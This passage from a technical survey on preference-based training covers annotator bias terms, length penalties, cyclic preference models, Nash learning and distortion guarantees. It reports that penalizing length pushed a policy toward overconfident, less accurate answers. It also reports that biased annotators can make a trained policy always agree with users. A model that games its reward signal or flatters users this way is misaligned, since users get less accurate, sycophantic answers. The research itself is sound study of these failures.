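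Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

### Bias terms for annotators

A developer can instead include the bias in the model of the annotators. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give each annotator k a number θₖ, the bonus that this person gives to responses with a named attribute. The log-odds of choosing A over B become

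r(A) − r(B) + θₖ × (g(A) − g(B))

where g is 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Training estimates the bonuses together with the policy, then leaves them out when the policy writes responses.

The votes can be used to estimate how the annotators differ, but not the bias they share. If one annotator gives long answers a bonus of 0.5 and another gives 0.1, the votes look the same as if length were truly worth 0.1 and the bonuses were 0.4 and 0. By default, the method keeps the attribute about as common as it was in the base policy's responses, which treats the whole shared preference as bias. The developer can choose another target, but can't determine it from the labels.

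To test the method on a known bias, the researchers signed responses with names associated with a gender and a race, then simulated 60 annotators who favoured some names. In a small Qwen model, ordinary DPO raised the probability of a woman's name from 50% to 96%, while DPO with bias terms raised it to about 55%. Across two attributes and two models, the bias terms removed 81% to 95% of the shift.

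The researchers tested real annotators' judgements using MultiPref, a public dataset that identifies who made each one. DPO lengthened the Qwen model's answers by 96 tokens on average, and bias terms removed about half of that increase. Nobody knows how much of the extra length was justified, so the researchers also compared how well the policy predicted votes on pairs of unequal length and on other pairs. With DPO alone, its predictions were 13 percentage points more accurate on the unequal pairs, a sign that it relied on length. With bias terms, the difference was at most 2 points. An existing length penalty removed more of the increase but made the difference negative, which means it replaced a preference for long answers with one for short answers.

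A version with one shared bonus for all annotators worked about as well as one with a separate bonus for each. The policy has no information about which annotator is judging, so only the shared part of the bias can affect it. The individual bonuses are still useful for identifying biased annotators. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that bias involving any attribute the developer fails to name stays in the policy.

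### When one bias replaces another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that removing one bias can shift optimization towards another bias. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps against a recent Skywork reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens of response. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

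| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so reinforcement learning alone was not the cause.

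The extra confidence has two plausible causes. Fein and colleagues found that reward models tend to favour confident answers, so a policy that can no longer earn more reward through length may earn it through confidence. A length penalty also removes some expressions of doubt directly, because they take up tokens. If length and confidence are normally distributed in the base policy's responses with a correlation of −0.5, a penalty that cuts length by one standard deviation raises confidence by half a standard deviation, even if the reward model ignores confidence. Varying the penalty alone doesn't separate the two causes, though the harm to users is the same.

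Other features of an answer can also be correlated with its length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people who had described a conflict and whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy did not clearly change.

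Tests on a fixed set of responses provably can't distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the testers know the true reward. The same corrected reward model can help one base policy and harm another, because their responses combine features differently. A published length correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 on one test set, but among responses to the same prompt, which is where optimization acts, all four of the newer reward models tested ended up favouring shorter answers.

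The way to check a correction is to optimize a policy against the reward model before and after it, then compare the resulting policies on true quality and on other features, including length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with all of this evidence. Even this check covers only the features that are measured.

### Matching the remedy to the error

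| Remedy | Random slips | Bias that annotators share | Honest disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several votes per pair, all kept | Helps | No effect | Helps to measure it |
| Majority label only | Helps | Harm: strengthens the bias | Harm: hides the minority |
| Loss correction for flips | Helps if the flip rate is right | Harm: enlarges the bias | Harm: exaggerates the gaps |
| Label smoothing | Limits memorization | Shrinks bias and quality gaps alike | Shrinks the gaps |
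| Removing or reversing labels that contradict the model | Helps if the flips are uniform | Harm: removes the labels that resisted the bias | Harm: treats the minority as noise |
| Ensemble | Reduces errors that differ between models | No effect | No effect |
| Training on ties | Little effect | Helps if the ties are truly equal | Harm if some people value the feature |
| Feature penalty or bias term | No effect | Helps with named features, but can shift optimization to others | Harm if some people value the feature |

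## Training on preferences that no single score can represent

The remedies so far keep one score per response and try to make it more accurate. When preferences form a cycle, no set of scores can represent them, so some researchers replace the reward model with a preference model. This model takes two responses to a prompt and estimates the probability that an annotator would choose the first. With no score to maximize, training usually aims for a policy whose responses would be preferred at least half the time against those of any other policy.

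### Comparing two responses directly

The simplest preference model is a language model that reads the prompt and both responses, then predicts the choice. Munos, Valko and colleagues used one to compare summaries in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). Such a model can learn that annotators choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time, because its three predictions don't have to be consistent with a single ranking.

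Munos and colleagues also expect a preference model to depend less than a Bradley–Terry model on which pairs the developer collects. With unlimited data, a preference model's estimate for A against B is the share of people who choose A, regardless of the other comparisons in the dataset. A response's Bradley–Terry score depends on which responses it is compared with and how often. If annotators never compare A with C, a preference model still has to estimate the result from similar pairs, but it doesn't have to add the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C, as a Bradley–Terry model does.

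Modeling preferences without a single score takes more compute. Scoring 64 candidates takes 64 runs of a reward model, while comparing every pair takes 2,016 runs of a preference model, or 4,032 to check both orders. Checking both orders matters because the prediction can depend on which response comes first, even if the developer shuffles the order in training.

### Giving each response a vector

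The General Preference Model avoids most of that cost. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, designed it to read one response at a time and return a vector, a list of numbers, instead of a score. In the smallest version each response gets two numbers. If A has (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), then

log-odds of choosing A over B = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

The product is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the responses reverses its sign, so the two probabilities add up to 100%. The two-dimensional vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1) are enough to produce a cycle.

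| Comparison | Calculation | Log-odds | Choices of the first response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A or B | 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 | 1 | 73% |
| B or C | 0 × (−1) − 1 × (−1) | 1 | 73% |
| C or A | (−1) × 0 − (−1) × 1 | 1 | 73% |

If the responses are drawn as arrows from one point, each response beats any other that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, so responses spread around the circle can beat one another in a loop. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every response has 1 as its second number, which reduces the formula to the difference between the first numbers. With longer vectors, the model adds up several such products, and with enough numbers it can match any set of pairwise log-odds.

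Zhang and colleagues tested the General Preference Model on four datasets, built from the AI ratings in UltraFeedback, that arrange qualities such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness in a cycle. The model predicted every choice correctly in all four, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 63% correctly. A single score can get at most two of the three pairs in a three-way cycle right, so 63% is close to the maximum, although Zhang and colleagues liken the Bradley–Terry results to guessing.

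The new model also did better on RewardBench, where accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small Gemma model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with Llama-3.1-8B. These figures use the best of several vector lengths. They are weak evidence about how well the model handles cycles, because each RewardBench pair has a fixed right answer and an ordinary score could rank the two responses correctly.

### A response that beats the whole cycle

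Two numbers per response can't represent a fourth response, D, that beats A, B and C while those three form a cycle. D beats only the arrows within half a turn anticlockwise of it. If A, B and C are all in that half-turn, their angles put them in a single order, so they can't form a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that vectors with more numbers can represent some such cases, but that for any fixed number there is a cycle that can't be represented together with an overall winner.

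Its solution, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, learns the two parts separately:

log-odds of choosing A over B = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic term

The cyclic term is the product of vectors described above. Because the model limits the size of the vectors, a high enough score lets D beat every member of the cycle. On synthetic data that mixed rankings with cycles, the hybrid learned faster and more accurately than the General Preference Model. The researchers also trained policies with the hybrid, relying mainly on the scores at first and bringing in the cyclic term later, so that a policy learns general quality before finer distinctions.

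The split resembles the Hodge decomposition, but it fully separates the ranking from the cycles only if the vectors average to zero across responses. Otherwise the cyclic term can contain part of the ranking, as it does when the second number in every vector is 1. The researchers assume a zero average but don't enforce it.

Both studies tested constructed cycles, so they show only that the models can represent a cycle when the data contain one.

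### A game in which each side wants to be chosen

A preference model alone doesn't say which response a policy should give. Munos and colleagues answer with a game. Two policies each write a response to the same prompt, a randomly drawn annotator picks one, and each policy tries to maximize its chance of being picked. Nash learning looks for the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

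π* = the π that maximizes the minimum, over all π′, of P(π chosen over π′)

This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain if only it changes its policy. Since the game is symmetric, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every opponent.

In the 70% cycle, suppose a policy writes A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Its win rates are

- 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.7c against an opponent that always writes A
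- 0.7a + 0.5b + 0.3c against one that always writes B
- 0.3a + 0.7b + 0.5c against one that always writes C

Suppose annotators prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. If a policy writes A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, its win rate against each response is at least 0.5 only when c ≥ b, a ≥ c and b ≥ a, so each probability must be one third. A policy that always wrote A would lose 70% of the time to one that always wrote C.

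When the margins in a cycle are unequal, each response's share is proportional to the majority's margin in the comparison between the other two. A larger margin for A over B therefore increases the share of C, which beats A. If annotators chose A over B 90% of the time and the other rates stayed at 70%, C would make up half of the responses and A and B a quarter each.

### A tiny change in the population

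Munos and colleagues use a cycle to argue that the game is more stable than a reward. In their example, one type of person always prefers A to B, a second always prefers B to C, and a third always prefers C to A. Each type is indifferent about the other two pairs and chooses at random.

| Share of people who prefer A to B | Share of each other type | Highest learned reward | Equilibrium shares of A, B and C |
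| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32.3% | 33.8% | B | 33.8%, 33.8%, 32.3% |
| 34.3% | 32.8% | A | 32.8%, 32.8%, 34.3% |

A shift of two percentage points in the population switches the reward-maximizing policy from always writing B to always writing A, but it changes each response's equilibrium share by at most two points.

The contrast depends on unlimited optimization. The scores of A and B differ by only about 0.02, so a policy that started out writing the three responses equally often would still write each of them between 30% and 37% of the time after KL-penalized training at β = 10. The equilibrium can also change sharply when preferences shift slightly. With just two responses and no KL penalty, a policy trained by Nash learning goes from always writing A to always writing B when the share of people who prefer A falls from 51% to 49%.

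### Maximal lotteries

Social choice theorists studied this equilibrium long before it was used to train language models. Germain Kreweras described maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed the idea in 1984. A maximal lottery is a random choice among options, with probabilities set so that no other option or lottery beats it on average in pairwise votes. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that Nash learning without a KL penalty produces a maximal lottery if undecided annotators pick each response equally often.

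If one option wins a majority against every other, the lottery always selects it. In the colour example, blue wins with or without green. After the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B by self-play, in which a policy competes against itself, it answered "blue" almost every time in both cases. When the preferences formed a perfect cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time, whereas the reward-trained policy had settled on green.

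Unlike the Borda count, maximal lotteries also handle near-duplicate answers well. If the base policy can phrase answer A in ten ways and annotators treat all ten alike, A's one-third probability is split among them, and B and C still have one third each.

### How much average benefit a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare reward-based training and Nash learning by how well they serve the average user. Each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each response, and

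distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy

A distortion of 2 means that users get half of what they could have had. The guarantees concern the worst possible population.

Gölz and colleagues assume that each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with that user's own utilities. The log-odds of choosing A over B are c times the difference in utility, where c measures how reliably people choose what benefits them more. (They write c as β, which has nothing to do with optimization strength.) They also assume unlimited comparisons and treat each prompt separately. Without a KL limit, the worst case for Nash learning is

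(c/2) × (1 + exp(−c)) / (1 − exp(−c))

and the worst case for reward-based training is at most the square of this.

| c | Choices of a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst distortion, Nash learning | Upper limit, reward-based training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

For large c, reward-based training can do at least about twice as badly as Nash learning. The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because their choices then reveal less about how much they care.

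With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee less distortion than Nash learning. Suppose c is 10 and 5% of users get a utility of 1 from response A and nothing from any other response, while the remaining 95% get nothing from A and 0.01 from every other response. Votes between A and any other response then split almost 50–50, even though A's average utility is about five times as high, so no method can identify A from those votes. Nash learning would fail on the Pell Grant in much the same way, because most students vote against mentioning it.

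A limit on KL divergence leaves the Nash guarantee unchanged but can make the worst case for reward-based training exponentially worse as c increases. In an example with c = 10, nearly everyone values A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while one user in 5,000 values B at 1 and the others at 0. Almost all comparisons involve C, and B beats C slightly more often than A does (2.5 times in 10,000 against 2.2), so B gets a higher reward score than A. If the base policy almost never writes C, the KL limit leaves a choice between A and B. Training on the reward then favors B, even though its average value to users is 500 times lower than A's. Nash learning instead uses the direct comparison between A and B, which A wins 73% of the time.

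This failure can occur only when the compared responses are very different from the base policy's. Developers often have annotators compare responses drawn from the base policy instead, and how badly reward-based training can do in that case is an open question.

A method with a better worst case can still do worse for some populations. If people in the colour example get a utility of 1 from their favourite, 0.5 from their second choice and 0 from their last, red gives an average of 0.7 and blue 0.6. The Borda count picks red, while the maximal lottery picks blue.

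Average utility can also hide losses for particular groups. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) simulated comparisons from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, then measured distortion separately for overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. For the worst-off group, Nash learning did worse than serving the four coffees at random (a distortion of 1.28 against 1.12). It raised the average for the whole population at the expense of several groups. A method that could serve different groups different coffees achieved 1.08. In a parallel test with AI-generated ratings of six answers, two of them factually wrong, Nash learning did better than random choice (1.36 against 1.74). Neither test included reward-based training.

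### Reaching the equilibrium

The guarantees apply to the equilibrium, which training may not reach. When preferences form a cycle, a policy that writes mostly A is pushed towards C, then B, then back to A. Simple self-play can therefore circle the equilibrium, so that only the average of all the policies it produces approaches the equilibrium. Storing and running that many language models is impractical. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) acknowledges that its own theory covers the average policy, although developers use the last one.

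Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of itself and the base policy, which reduces the circling. They proved that the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most 8β²/(T + 1), where the equilibrium includes a KL penalty of strength 1/β. At β = 10, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 steps. The proof assumes exact knowledge of the preferences and a policy that can set each response's probability freely.

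Reaching the equilibrium is harder with a weaker penalty. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that the last policy can reach it with no penalty at all, but only if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. That seems unlikely for language, because a response that loses to every alternative gets zero probability in any equilibrium. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that when the algorithm also has to learn the preferences as it goes, the losses of a standard method can grow exponentially with β. They designed a version that avoids this growth by exploring more widely.

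The evidence that Nash learning beats reward-based training in practice is weak. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, cites a 59.8% win rate against a reward-trained policy in Munos and colleagues' summarization experiment. That was the best result among twelve variants, seven of which lost to the reward-trained policy. Munos and colleagues say the experiment wasn't meant to show that Nash learning is better, since the preference model and the reward model may have differed in quality.

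### Do cycles explain the gains?

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) built their own version of Direct Nash Optimization, which approximates the game with repeated rounds of DPO. After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o had risen from 31.7% to 45.3%, compared with 37.0% for ordinary DPO on existing data. They ran each setting only once. GPT-4o was also the annotator, the judge and the opponent, so some of the gain may reflect its bias toward answers like its own.

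These gains can't come from representing cycles. GPT-4o gave each candidate a score from 0 to 6, and the researchers paired high-scoring candidates with low-scoring ones, so the pairs within each round always fit a ranking. The gains more likely come from fresh responses from the current policy and good example answers from GPT-4o. Removing the example answers lowered performance by 6 to 10 points in a separate test, as did removing the data reused from earlier rounds. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's guarantees don't apply to the practical method.

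The better AI judges have low rates of intransitivity and there is little data on people, so there is little reason to expect that cycles matter much in ordinary preference data. Even without cycles, Nash learning follows head-to-head majorities, while a reward model follows the Borda count. A developer who prefers the majority rule could use it to rank responses without setting up a game.

When preferences are really cyclic, users may not want the game's solution. If each of three responses has a one-third chance, a user who asks the same question twice gets different answers two thirds of the time. That is harmless for a poem but confusing for medical advice. This lottery also doesn't raise average satisfaction in the bread example, because each answer is one group's first choice, another's second and the remaining group's last. It does stop the same group from getting its last choice every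 time, but that benefit disappears if the developer sets the model to always give its most likely answer, which is nearly how Tsai and colleagues ran their tests.

### A biased majority still wins

Random slips do less harm to the game than to a single score. A uniform flip rate shrinks every preference's distance from 50% by the same factor, and multiplying all the payoffs in a game by the same positive number doesn't change its equilibrium. With unlimited data, uniform slips therefore leave the Nash policy unchanged if there is no KL penalty, and have the same effect as a smaller β if there is one. With few labels, a preference model's extra flexibility is a weakness because it can fit cycles that arose by chance.

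The game does not remove consistent bias. If annotators choose the agreeing response in 55% of comparisons between equally good answers, an accurate preference model predicts 55%, and agreement wins the game. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy always agrees with the user. With a penalty, agreement still grows as β rises, but more slowly than under a learned reward. Starting from 20% of responses, it reaches 65% at β = 40 instead of β = 10. Growth is slower because the game's payoffs are probabilities, which vary less than log-odds. A developer who raises β to get the same improvement in quality also gets the same bias.

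A majority's honest preference can also determine every answer the policy gives. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, show that Nash learning can collapse to the one answer that most people prefer, so offering users several samples adds almost nothing. They propose a game with more players, which keeps the answers varied. If the policy offers k samples and each user picks a favourite, that favourite wins at least k/(k + 1) of comparisons with any single answer, or 80% for four samples. This would help the 45% who want thorough answers when 55% want brief ones, but the method can't distinguish that minority from annotators who resisted a bias.

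Zhang and colleagues' policy results suggest that replacing a Bradley–Terry model with a General Preference Model does not remove length bias. They trained policies against each, using two model sizes and two training methods. In all four comparisons after the last round, the General Preference Model's policies gave longer answers and had a higher raw win rate, but a lower win rate after adjusting for length. In the most extreme case, their answers averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for the Bradley–Terry policy.
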